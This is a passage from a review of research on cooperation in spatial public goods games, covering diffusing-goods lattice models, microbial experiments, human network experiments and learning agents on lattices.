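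The good that goes to more distant cells has no net effect. If it gives a distant cell an extra offspring, that offspring fills a site that a cell two steps further on could have filled. Cells inherit their type from neighbours, so these two cells are on average equally related to the producer, and the producer's relatives lose as much as they gain, much as in Taylor's 1992 model.

The condition also covers goods that spread in other ways, as long as the pattern looks the same from every cell. If the G players in a producer's group share the producer's contribution equally, φ₀ and φ₁ are both 1/G and b/c is the multiplication factor r. The condition then becomes r > G/2, which also follows from the work of Ohtsuki and colleagues for focal payoffs under death-birth updating.

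For a wandering good, the formulas in the paper give these minimum values of b/c:

| Average steps λ | Row, 2 neighbours | Square lattice, 4 neighbours | Triangular lattice, 6 neighbours | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.66 | 2.85 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 5.49 | 6.01 | 11 |

Cooperation is harder when the good spreads more widely, because the producer uses less of it and its neighbours' shares don't rise enough to make up for the loss. Having more neighbours has a similar effect. At λ = 3, a producer in a row uses 38% of its good and each neighbour uses 17%. On the triangular lattice, the producer uses 29% and each neighbour only 6%, because the good can leave in more directions and is less likely to return. The model therefore predicts less cooperation in three-dimensional colonies than in flat ones. Simulations on a 15 × 15 triangular lattice,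 where producing the good lowered a cell's reproductive rate by 5% of the baseline, agreed with the calculated threshold.

Flat yeast colonies are roughly triangular lattices, and Allen and colleagues put λ for yeast at about 3. They calculate that a glucose molecule in a dense colony travels about 10 micrometres, or three cell lengths, in the roughly one second before a cell absorbs it. But λ is measured in steps, and a random walker needs about nine steps to end up three cell lengths from where it started. This puts λ closer to 10 and roughly doubles the b/c that producers need.

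Other goods travel further. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) review measurements of these ranges in *Influence of cell–cell distance on the ecology and evolution of microbial communities*. Amino acids and simple sugars typically act over 3 to 25 micrometres, and secreted enzymes and iron-collecting molecules over up to about 100, because cells can reuse them instead of consuming them.

Some of the good may also break down or escape from the colony. This keeps the benefits closer to the producer but leaves less to share, and Allen and colleagues show that the net effect always hurts producers. If the good breaks down as fast as cells use it, both λ and b fall by half. At λ = 3 on the triangular lattice, producers then need a b/c of about 4.0 instead of 2.85.

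### When density varies

A microbial population usually grows when food is plentiful, whereas Allen and colleagues kept every site occupied. Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, let density change. Their model has no lattice. It describes the densities of cooperators, u, and defectors, v, at each point of a continuous surface:

∂u/∂t = D_C ∇²u + u[w(f_C + b) − d]

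∂v/∂t = D_D ∇²v + v[w(f_D + b) − d]

The first term in each equation describes movement, with D_C and D_D setting how fast each type spreads. The second describes births and deaths. Payoffs from the public goods game, f_C and f_D, add to a baseline birth rate b (not the benefit in the previous model), and d is the death rate. The factor w = 1 − u − v is the free space, so births slow as the surface fills. If d is greater than b, defectors alone die out, because they don't produce the good that would raise their birth rate.

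Density also sets the size of the groups. At r = 3, a unit contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor in a group of five but 1.5 in a group of two. When defectors become common, the population thins out, groups shrink and contributors start to get back more than they put in. The population then recovers, groups grow and defectors regain the advantage. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* (2019) credits this feedback with letting the two types coexist.

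On a surface, the outcome depends on how fast each type moves. Slow-moving cooperators build up dense, productive patches, which fast-moving defectors find and exploit. The resulting pattern can be fixed or keep changing irregularly. Wakano and Hauert (2011) trace the irregular patterns to two instabilities that act together. One makes densities oscillate over time, and the other breaks a uniform population into patches, a process Alan Turing first described.

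These patterns resemble Nowak and May's, but cooperators survive for a different reason. Some groups become so small that r exceeds the group size, which removes the dilemma in those groups, much as in Wang and colleagues' lattices with empty sites. The model is therefore weak evidence that clusters protect cooperators at a fixed density, but it describes microbes better than a full lattice does.

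### Thickened media

If clustering helps producers, they should do better when cells can't move far. Kümmerli and colleagues tested this in 2009 with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can take it up. They compared how well producers and non-producing mutants did in media of different viscosity. The 2012 review *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* reports that in thicker media, both the cells and the siderophores moved more slowly, and the mutants could no longer take over.

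In this experiment, as on the lattice, offspring stay near their parents and benefits stay near the producer, but the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. Siderophores that diffuse more slowly are more likely to reach the producer's relatives, but they are also more likely to return to the producer itself, and to that extent secreting them is no longer cooperative. The review makes the same point. On the lattice, a cooperator's own share of its contribution is fixed at r/G, so only clustering can help it.

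Le Gac and Doebeli got a different result in 2010 with *Escherichia coli* that secrete colicin, a toxin that kills competing bacteria. They let the bacteria evolve for several hundred generations in viscous and non-viscous environments. Cooperation declined in every population, although less in the viscous ones. Mutants that resisted the toxin without making it became common in all the non-viscous populations, but appeared in only a few of the viscous ones and stayed rare there. Viscosity gave the toxin producers no advantage when Le Gac and Doebeli competed strains that differed only in the relevant mutations, even though the evolved populations had seemed to support clustering.

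Allen and colleagues explain the disagreement by how far the goods spread. Viscosity held cells in place in both experiments, but it slowed the siderophores considerably while the colicin still spread widely. In their model, keeping cells in place helps much less when λ is large. Le Gac and Doebeli also concluded that the effect of viscosity depends on how the good spreads as well as on how the cells move. The explanation is plausible, but Allen and colleagues designed their model for goods that directly speed up growth, whereas colicin helps producers by killing their rivals.

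### Colonies that grow outwards

Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, tested yeast colonies with room to grow. Their cooperators secreted invertase, and their defectors lacked the gene for it. In the usual growth medium, the two strains play a snowdrift game, in which cooperators do well when rare and so would survive even without spatial structure. The team therefore used a richer medium on which defectors could also grow alone, though more slowly than cooperators. They made the defectors resistant to cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth, so they could raise the cost of cooperating by adding more of the drug.

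In shaken liquid, the cooperators' share of the population fell, whatever its starting value, once the drug imposed a cost. On agar, a drop of the same mixture grew into a colony over seven days. The cooperators' share at first fell about as fast as in liquid, then recovered as the colony spread. Their share rose over a range of imposed costs, even when they started at 10% or 1% of the cells. On glucose, where invertase brings no benefit, cooperators that started at 90% declined whenever the medium contained the drug. The gain on table sugar therefore came from cooperation, not from another difference between the strains.

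Photographs of the colonies, with cooperators in red and defectors in green, show how this happened. Only a few cells at the edge of a colony produced the next stretch of growth, so by chance each part of the edge soon held only one type. The colony divided into sectors of a single colour, like slices of a pie. Cooperator sectors grew outwards faster and spread into the space of neighbouring defector sectors, which Van Dyken and colleagues call "survival of the fastest".

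In their theory, the edge of a sector advances at a speed proportional to the square root of the growth rate at that edge. If the public good adds 0.5 to a baseline growth rate of 1 and producing it subtracts 0.1, a sector of cooperators grows at 1.4 and its edge advances about 18% faster than that of a defector sector. Defectors can still invade the cooperators from behind, but this invasion moves at less than a third of the speed of a defector edge, so it never catches up with the front.

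Simulations supported the role of competition between sectors. Each site of a strip held up to 50 cells, and cooperators made up 10% of the starting population. After 200 generations, cooperators made up at most about 10% of the front when the strip was one site wide, so that no sector had a neighbour to overtake, but a much larger share when it was 25 sites wide.

As in the lattice model, yeast cells can't move by themselves, offspring stay beside their parents, and clusters form from a random mixture. But the lattice model has no expanding edge. A border cooperator on a full lattice must take a site from a defector that may be exploiting it, whereas these cooperators spread mostly by reaching empty ground first. Room to expand also reduces competition among relatives, which can cancel the benefit of staying together. Van Dyken and colleagues note that the cooperators' advantage lasts only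 while the colony is expanding, and suggest that repeated cycles of expansion and contraction may be necessary to maintain it.

Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, also found that expansion helped yeast cooperators. Cooperators became more common at the expanding front and could outrun an invading wave of defectors.

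### Biofilms on a food source

Many bacteria live in biofilms, dense layers of cells attached to a surface by material they secrete. In *Solutions to the Public Goods Dilemma in Bacterial Biofilms*, Drescher, Nadell and colleagues (2014) studied *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera. In the sea, it feeds on chitin, the material of crustacean shells, by secreting enzymes called chitinases that break it down into soluble sugars. A mutant without these enzymes can live on sugars released by other cells.

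In shaken cultures with chitin flakes as the only source of carbon and nitrogen, producers grew 4.1% more slowly than non-producers when they made up more than a fifth of the starting cells. Below that share they had a slight advantage, perhaps because the sugars were so scarce that shaking didn't spread them evenly. A mutant that made a broken version of the enzymes did no better than the producers, which confirms that the cost comes from making the enzymes.

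Drescher and colleagues then left the cultures unshaken so that clusters could form on the flakes. Producers still gained when rare and lost ground when common, even when the first cells were about 350 micrometres apart on average. The sugars spread through the whole chamber in less than five hours, while the competition lasted 180 hours. Cells therefore reproduced locally but shared food with all the others, and clustering helped producers as little as it did in Flores and colleagues' simulations with randomly drawn co-players.

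Two changes let producers outcompete non-producers whatever their starting share. One was a mutation that makes cells secrete much more of the material that holds a biofilm together. When Drescher and colleagues gave it to both strains, the biofilms grew thicker, and producers and non-producers mixed less. In a mathematical model, increasing the thickness from one layer of cells to five cut the amount of sugar that escaped by a factor of 100,000, because cells in the upper layers used it before it could escape. In some unshaken cultures, producers acquired such mutations spontaneously and came to dominate the areas with the most growth.

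The other change was to run water over the flakes at 13 to 2,100 micrometres per second. The current washed away the sugars that would otherwise have reached non-producers, and producers outcompeted non-producers even in thin biofilms.

The effect of the current seems to contradict Allen and colleagues' model, in which any loss of the good harms producers, but the two cases differ in what cells can live on. In the model, cells reproduce at a baseline rate without the good, and making it lowers a producer's reproduction by the same amount however little of it the producer receives. On the flakes, cells had almost nothing to live on except the sugars from chitin, so a non-producer far from any producer could hardly grow once the current had carried the shared sugars away. Neither study tested this explanation.

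The biofilm experiments resemble a lattice more closely than the expanding colonies do, because cells compete on a surface of limited size. But the number of cells still changes, and cells in a group get different amounts of sugar depending on their distance from the chitin and how many cells lie in between.

Growing in a biofilm is not enough by itself to protect producers. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012) studied *P. aeruginosa* mutants that do not take part in the chemical signalling that makes cells produce several shared goods. The mutants exploited the other cells inside biofilms, which became thinner, less dense and less resistant to antibiotics. But in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) found that cooperating and cheating *E. coli* coexisted more stably in microfabricated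 habitats than in well-mixed flasks.

### Swarms that lose their cooperators

*The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest evidence against the idea that growing over a surface favours cooperators. The experiments put bacteria through repeated cycles of swarming across agar, which they do with the help of a slippery substance that they secrete together. Cheaters that left the secretion to their neighbours invaded on agar but not in well-mixed liquid, the opposite of what most of the theory predicts. Eventually the colonies no longer made enough of the substance to spread, as The Microbiologist reports. Luo and colleagues attribute the invasion to expansion prolonging cooperative swarming, during which cells are open to cheating.

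*Bacillus subtilis* behaved similarly in *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* (2024). A mutant that doesn't make the slippery substance surfactin cannot swarm alone, but it can when mixed with the parent strain. The researchers repeatedly used cells from the edge of a swarm to start a new one. The mutants spread until none of the six populations could swarm. This result is especially hard to reconcile with survival of the fastest, which predicts that cooperators should be most common at the edge, where the cells were sampled.

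Two differences between the yeast and the swarming bacteria could explain their opposite outcomes. Yeast cells stay where they are born, and Van Dyken and colleagues expected cooperators to benefit only where movement across sector boundaries is slow compared with the outward expansion. Swarming cells move, and their secretion helps them travel, so cheaters may keep up with the front. Each new swarming cycle also starts from cells collected from the previous one, which can mix sectors that had begun to separate. Researchers would have to vary movement and mixing separately to learn which matters more.

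Viscosity helps cooperators keep more of the good they produce and live among other cooperators. Other recent experiments separate these two effects. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew invertase-producing yeast together with non-producers for about 200 generations. The producers became more common in every parallel population. In each one, they had duplicated parts of their genome, which probably let them keep more of the glucose and fructose they released. In Allen and colleagues' terms, this raises φ₀, the share of the good a producer keeps, which can help producers without any clustering.

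*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) studies *E. coli* cooperators that die when exposed to an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down, so only surviving cells benefit. This cooperation can succeed if the population is divided into subgroups that each start from one or two cells, because the survivors are then mostly relatives of the cells that died. Unlike clusters on a lattice, the subgroups are separate and have no borders where cooperators must resist invasion by defectors.

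Over longer periods, limited movement seems to favour cooperation. Figueiredo, Wagner and Kümmerli tracked *P. aeruginosa*'s production of an iron-collecting molecule for 1,200 generations in nine environments. According to the University of Zurich, selection for more cooperation was particularly strong where cells dispersed less.

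## Experiments with people on lattices, and players that learn, 2010–2026

People, unlike yeast cells, which inherit their type, can change strategy at any moment and for any reason. Experiments with people on lattices therefore jointly test the assumptions that fixed neighbours help cooperators and that players copy neighbours who earn more. Most of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, but participants chose one action per round for all their neighbours, so the choice resembled the one in a public goods game with focal payoffs.

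### Fixed neighbours against reshuffled ones

In 2010 Arne Traulsen, Dirk Semmann and colleagues published an experiment with 400 people on 4 × 4 lattices with wrapped edges. Everyone played with their four nearest neighbours, and cooperating gave each neighbour three times what it cost. Fifteen groups of sixteen kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds. In ten other groups, the experimenters moved everyone to a random site after each round. After every round, participants saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

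In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) compared treatments with fixed and changing neighbours. Cooperation declined over time in both but did not disappear, and they found no significant difference in its level or rate of decline. The median participant earned €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones.

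A 4 × 4 lattice leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. This is Nowak and May's game with b = 10/7 (about 1.43), without self-interaction. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with new neighbours every round, then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours again, in new positions.

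In the first part, where neighbours were fixed, more than half the students cooperated at the start, but cooperation fell to a steady low level within about 25 rounds. In the second part, where neighbours were reshuffled, it stayed near 20% throughout. The third part, with fixed neighbours again, began at 32% and fell faster than the first. Both parts with fixed neighbours ended close to 20%. Everyone went through the parts in the same order, so the third part probably started low because the students already had experience of the game. The order can't easily explain why cooperation ended no higher in the first part than in the others.

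Grujić and colleagues also simulated Nowak and May's rule, under which players copy their highest-scoring neighbour, with the same payoffs and lattice. Depending on the starting arrangement, the simulated players ended up either all defecting or nearly all cooperating, and no run settled near 20% cooperation.

In 2012 Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with more than a thousand high-school students on two networks. One was a lattice with four neighbours per player, and the other was irregular, with an average of 3.13. Cooperation changed over time much as it had in the smaller experiments, and neither network promoted it.

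Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran a ten-round public goods game online. Each of the 24 players had five neighbours and could contribute any number of the 10 points they received each round. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and to each neighbour, so r was 2.4 in a group of six. The five networks ranged from four separate, fully connected groups (clustering coefficient 1) to a random network with almost no triangles (0.09).

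Average contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks, and the differences between them were not significant in any round. But Suri and Watts had no treatment with reshuffled neighbours, so their result concerns the shape of a fixed network and cannot show whether having fixed neighbours helps.

### A ring on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed because of their payoffs. They started from the rule that, under death-birth updating, cooperation is favoured when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours (b/c > k). They placed participants on a ring, linked to one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points, while defecting cost nothing.

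The first experiment had 109 participants, recruited at Yale, who played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each had two neighbours, and the benefit was 60 points, so b/c was 6. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed high, with no significant trend. When the experimenters reshuffled positions every round, cooperation declined. In the second half, people with fixed neighbours cooperated more than those who were reshuffled, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

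In the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Each person had two, four or six neighbours (k), and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c > k, and kept falling in the other six. In the final round, people cooperated no more where b/c equalled k than where b/c was below k. When neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation declined even in the three combinations where b/c > k.

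Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperated minus the share of a defector's neighbours who cooperated. As the theory predicted, clustering rose quickly above zero when b/c was greater than k and did not differ significantly from zero otherwise. Defectors earned clearly more than cooperators in the six combinations of b/c and k where b/c was not greater than k, but not significantly more in the three where it was.

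### Do the payoffs explain the conflict?

The experiments can be compared by the ratio of benefit to cost. When a prisoner's dilemma does not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, the corresponding ratio is

(T + R − P − S) / (T − R + P − S)

With the Madrid payoffs this is 17/3, or 5.67, which is less than the eight neighbours each student had.

| Experiment | Network | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Result with fixed neighbours |
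|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2010 | 4 × 4 lattice | 4 | 3 | Same decline as with reshuffling |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 13 × 13 lattice | 8 | 5.67 | Falls to the level with reshuffling, about 20% |
| Suri and Watts, 2011 | Five networks of 24 | 5 | 3.3 | Declines on all five |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012 | Lattice | 4 | 5.67 | No gain |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012 | Irregular network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | No gain |
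| Rand and colleagues, 2014, students | Ring | 2 | 6 | Stable, unlike with reshuffling |
| Rand and colleagues, 2014, online | Ring | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable only if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours |

Rand and colleagues give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.67 for the public goods experiment, but the payoffs in its instructions imply 3.3. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 points, or 0.12 per neighbour, and each neighbour gains 0.4. Both ratios are below 5, so the conclusion is the same.

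The exceptions in the table are the two networks of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Rand and colleagues reply that this study produced only one run on each network and that high-school students may experiment more than older participants. Having only one run per network limits the statistics, but a large lattice also gives clusters far more room than a ring of eight or 24 people. The point about students is a conjecture. Cooperation was not stable in a 2007 study by Kirchkamp and Nagel either, although the ratio was 5 and some participants had only four neighbours. Those participants had to infer the payoff rules from the results of each round, so they had more reason to experiment.

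The length of the games explains less. Cooperation fell in games of 10, 25 and about 50 rounds, but it lasted for 50 rounds on the ring. Length does limit how much the second ring experiment can show. Its online games ended after 15 rounds, and the finding that cooperation was stable rests on the last seven, whereas cooperation in Madrid took about 25 rounds to settle. The 50-round experiment tested only one combination of payoffs and neighbours, so the evidence that the dividing line lies at b/c = k, and not just somewhere among high ratios, comes from short games. When Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio itself, the difference in the final round was only just significant.

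Agreement with b/c > k also doesn't mean that participants followed the model behind it. Pairwise comparison predicts that cooperation fails in the 50-round experiment, because a defector at the end of a cluster on such a ring always earns more than the cooperator beside it. On the square lattice, pairwise comparison requires a much higher benefit-to-cost ratio than the b/c > k rule. The lowest survival threshold with focal payoffs, r of about 4.3, corresponds to a ratio of 25. The experiment of Traulsen and colleagues had a ratio of 3, so the standard lattice model would predict that cooperation fails there too.

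### What participants did instead of copying the best

Roughly three-quarters of the decisions in the fixed groups of the 2010 experiments matched the last move of the neighbour who had earned most. These matches do not necessarily show copying, because the highest earner in a neighbourhood is almost always a defector, so anyone who defects appears to copy. To separate copying from coincidence, both analyses kept each player's sequence of moves, assigned the players to random positions, and counted the matches again.

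In Madrid, the real arrangement produced no more matches than the random ones, and no student reported copying the best neighbour in the questionnaire. In the data of Traulsen and colleagues, real neighbours matched slightly but significantly more often. Players were also more likely to switch strategy the larger the payoff lead of the best-earning neighbour who had played the other one, as in the pairwise-comparison formula. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) tested the effect of information directly, in games of 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Participants who could see their neighbours' payoffs tended to imitate the more successful ones, and did so more strongly the larger the difference, though copying describes only part of what people do.

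Players' choices followed a more regular pattern, depending on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on what they themselves had just done. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. In the third part of the Madrid experiment, students who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and the probability rose with each additional cooperator. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. A defector surrounded by cooperators was already earning a high payoff and had little reason to change.

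In the third part, 91 of the 169 students were conditional cooperators, 69 defected more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and only nine cooperated that often. A simulation in which everyone followed the average conditional rule roughly matched the observed level of cooperation but gave too narrow a spread of earnings. Adding the steady defectors and cooperators corrected the spread. The nine steady cooperators averaged 1.33 neighbours of their own type, against 0.39 expected by chance, but Grujić and colleagues rightly thought nine people too few to support a claim about clustering.

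The two lattice experiments gave conflicting evidence about why people cooperate conditionally. In Madrid, when neighbours changed every round, students who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again after seeing more cooperators, the reverse of the pattern with fixed neighbours. This suggests reciprocity, since there is little point in rewarding or retaliating against people who are about to leave. Traulsen and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed and changing neighbours. The Madrid students had already played with fixed neighbours and could compare the two, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

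To test conditional cooperation, Suri and Watts ran 30 further games in which they replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more when the programs contributed everything and less when they contributed nothing. If two connected people shared a program as a neighbour, their contributions became more alike, but fell as readily as they rose. This explains why networks with many triangles did not raise contributions.

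The influence did not spread far either. In 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the four contributing programs in two adjacent pairs. People next to two programs contributed less than people next to one, perhaps because generous neighbours encouraged free-riding. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did in games without programs. A cluster of cooperators on a lattice holds its border because the players behind the border keep contributing, and people next to generous neighbours did not do so reliably.

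### Random changes and the cost of losing an interior

A player in the basic lattice model never switches to a strategy that no neighbour uses, but people often do. In an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, participants surrounded entirely by cooperators, or entirely by defectors, frequently switched to the other strategy. They did so less as the game went on, but never stopped. When a cooperator inside a cluster switches in this way, the cluster breaks up from within.

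Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules fitted to the experimental data: copying the best neighbour, pairwise comparison, and moody conditional cooperation. The first two included random switching at the observed rate. With all three, cooperation was the same whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, even on much larger lattices than in the experiment. The lattice helped cooperation only when players copied the best neighbour and never switched at random. So the small size of the experimental lattices probably does not explain the negative result, although the simulations covered only one set of payoffs.

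Cooperators switched at random less often where cooperation survived. In Rand and colleagues' ring experiments, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected next in 14.1% of cases when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was at most the number of neighbours k, and in 5.1% when it was higher. With switching at 5.1%, cooperation should survive in theory if b/c is at least 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. All three of their combinations with b/c above k meet this condition. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperating at about the same rate in both cases, 15.7% and 17.4%.

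Cooperators who switched to defection while surrounded by cooperators may not have done so at random. In the most favourable combination, such a player earned 100 points and could have earned 120 by defecting. In the least favourable, defecting would have raised the payoff from 60 to 120. The lower rate of switching in the most favourable combination may therefore reflect the smaller gain from defecting, which a model with a fixed error rate leaves out.

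### What this implies for a model without memory

A moody conditional cooperator has to remember its own move and its neighbours' moves from the previous round. Clusters in the basic lattice model depend on cooperators having no such memory. On a straight border with the Madrid payoffs, a front-row cooperator following the copy-the-best rule keeps cooperating because its second-row neighbours earn the most. A person in the same position may stop cooperating because three neighbours exploited them, and would then seldom start again. Someone who continues with a probability of 80% each round has only an 11% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Once front-row players stop cooperating, the second row becomes the border.

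Memory can also sustain cooperation without clusters, which complicates the positive result. Fixed neighbours let cooperators cluster, but they also let people respond to what the same neighbours did earlier. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play can't be the whole explanation, since cooperation declined in other games with fixed neighbours, including their own games with unfavourable combinations of benefit and number of neighbours. But reciprocity should also work better when benefits are high and there are few neighbours. A player with two neighbours can direct a response at them more clearly than a player with eight. Reshuffling neighbours removes both clustering and reciprocity, so comparing fixed with reshuffled neighbours doesn't show how much each contributed.

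Rand and colleagues mention another explanation that involves no copying. If b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour covers the full cost of cooperating. On the ring with two neighbours and a benefit of 60, cooperating costs 20 points in total, so a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour comes out ahead. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same dividing line at b/c = k.

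Perc and colleagues caution that when an experiment reproduces a model's payoffs exactly, participants can work out what is in their interest and act on it. A positive result then shows that the mechanism can work under those payoffs, but not that it operates in everyday life. They also describe experiments in which people can choose their partners, which the basic lattice does not allow. When 30% of pairs could form or break their link in each round, cooperation remained stable, while it declined in the same game on fixed networks. People left defectors and connected to cooperators, and some defectors began to cooperate to attract partners.

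In experiments, fixed neighbours can help people cooperate when payoffs are generous and neighbours few, but probably not mainly because successful strategies spread by copying, as they do in the lattice models. None of the main experiments compared fixed with reshuffled neighbours in a group game with accumulated payoffs, the version in which cooperators inside a cluster most strongly support those at its border.

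### Cooperators who hold back from defectors

Conditional cooperation does not necessarily undermine clusters. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) put conditional cooperators on the square lattice in groups of five, with accumulated payoffs, pairwise comparison and K = 0.5. A player of type Cᵢ contributes to a pool only if at least i of the other four group members are cooperators of any type, so C₀ always contributes and C₄ contributes only when all four others are cooperators. Defectors never contribute.

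Szolnoki and Perc started with equal shares of defectors, unconditional cooperators and one type of conditional cooperator. The more cautious the conditional type was, the lower the r at which defectors vanished. With C₄, the most cautious type, defectors vanished even when r was barely above 1, without any player punishing another.

A C₄ player contributes only to groups of five cooperators, so it never contributes to a group that contains a defector. When only C₄ players and defectors remain, a defector therefore earns nothing, wherever it stands. A C₄ player in the front row of a straight border still belongs to one group made up entirely of its own type, centred on the player behind it, and earns r − 1 there. At r = 3, a lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 12 and each of its neighbours earns 8.8. Among C₄ players, the defector earns 0 and each neighbour earns 6, from the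 three groups that do not include the defector.

Defectors end up enclosed in rounded patches, which Szolnoki and Perc call bubbles, and the surrounding cooperators close in on them. A simple calculation for a stepped border gives a threshold of r = G − i for type Cᵢ, which is 5 for unconditional cooperators and 1 for C₄. The calculation ranks the types correctly but gets the threshold values wrong, since unconditional cooperators survive at r as low as 3.75.

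With all six types present at r = 1.05, defectors first eliminated the four less cautious types of cooperator. C₄ players, the most cautious type, then eliminated the defectors. The less cautious types had been holding C₄ back, because defectors profited from their contributions and because they took sites from C₄ players. At r = 4.5, all five cooperating types outlasted the defectors. They then all contributed and earned equal payoffs, so only chance decided which type eventually took over.

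Szolnoki and Perc say that the effect cannot occur in a well-mixed population, which is true of the bubbles but not of the payoff advantage. In a mixed population of only C₄ players and defectors, defectors still earn nothing and C₄ players earn r − 1 whenever they meet four others of their type. If a third of the population is C₄, a C₄ player meets four others in only one group in 81, so the advantage is tiny at first. Clusters bring cooperators together and so make such groups common from the start, while the condition on contributing stops the exploitation.

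A C₄ player also knows before contributing whether the others are willing to cooperate, whereas participants in the experiments could only infer it from earlier rounds. Results were the same under a stricter rule, in which players counted only others who were no more cautious than themselves, but that rule also assumes that players recognise one another's types. The model doesn't show that conditional cooperators who learn from the last round would enclose defectors, and they didn't enclose them in the experiments.

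### Players that learn from their own payoffs

Reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that earned high payoffs, is another proposed explanation for moody cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) uses a version based on aspiration levels. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, also attribute people's behaviour in these games to learning.

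The pattern follows almost directly from the payoffs. A player who cooperates among many cooperators earns well and is likely to cooperate again, while one who cooperates among defectors earns little and switches. A player who defects among many cooperators earns even more and keeps defecting. So, as in the experiments, the probability of cooperating rises with the number of cooperating neighbours if the player last cooperated, and falls with that number if the player last defected. Players do not need to count their cooperating neighbours, because their own payoffs reflect how many there were.

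In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, the results hardly depended on who was connected to whom, which fits the experiments in which fixed neighbours made no difference. This also suggests that clusters no longer help cooperators survive once players stop copying one another.

Recent work with more powerful learners points the same way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, trained players on a 200 × 200 lattice with groups of five and accumulated payoffs. Their method, proximal policy optimization, adjusts a neural network in small steps towards actions that bring more reward than expected. All 40,000 players share one network. Its inputs are the player's last move, the number and proportion of cooperating neighbours (which carry the same information), and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice.

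Without punishment, the outcome depended on how strongly the training rewarded exploration, that is, keeping choices varied. At r = 5, all players defected when the weight on exploration was 0.001 and all cooperated when it was 0.01. With heavier weights, cooperation appeared at lower values of r, 4.6 for a weight of 0.05 and 4.5 for a weight of 0.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to players escaping defection by trying alternatives. A heavy weight also keeps some choices random, so part of the cooperation below r = 5 may come from the training method.

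A threshold near 5 means that the lattice barely helps these learners cooperate. Imitators in the same game start to cooperate at r = 3.74. A learner that follows its own reward, like a best-reply player, gains from contributing only when r is above G. A successful cluster also can't spread, because nobody copies it.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty that takes an amount p from a defector's payoff for each cooperating neighbour. The penalty brought cooperation at lower values of r, so this result depends on punishment. This kind of punishment is especially favourable to cooperation because imposing it doesn't reduce the cooperators' payoffs, which means there are no second-order free-riders.

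The penalty also makes the neighbourhood matter again. With n cooperating neighbours, contributing pays immediately if

r > 5 − np

With p = 0.5, the baseline value used by Yang and colleagues, a player surrounded by four cooperators gains from contributing if r is above 3, while a player surrounded by defectors needs r above 5. At r = 4, a player gains only if at least three neighbours cooperate. Players inside a cluster therefore have a reason to keep contributing that players outside it lack. This incentive comes from the penalty rule, which penalizes defectors more where cooperators are common, and not from players copying successful neighbours.

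## Calculated thresholds for group games, 2014–2026

A condition such as r > 5 − np follows directly from the payoffs when players pursue their own reward, but not when they imitate others, because the return from contributing then depends on how contributors are arranged on the network, and imitation keeps changing that arrangement. Researchers therefore relied on simulation for group games on networks between the extremes of a ring and a mixed population. From 2014 they also calculated thresholds for weak selection.

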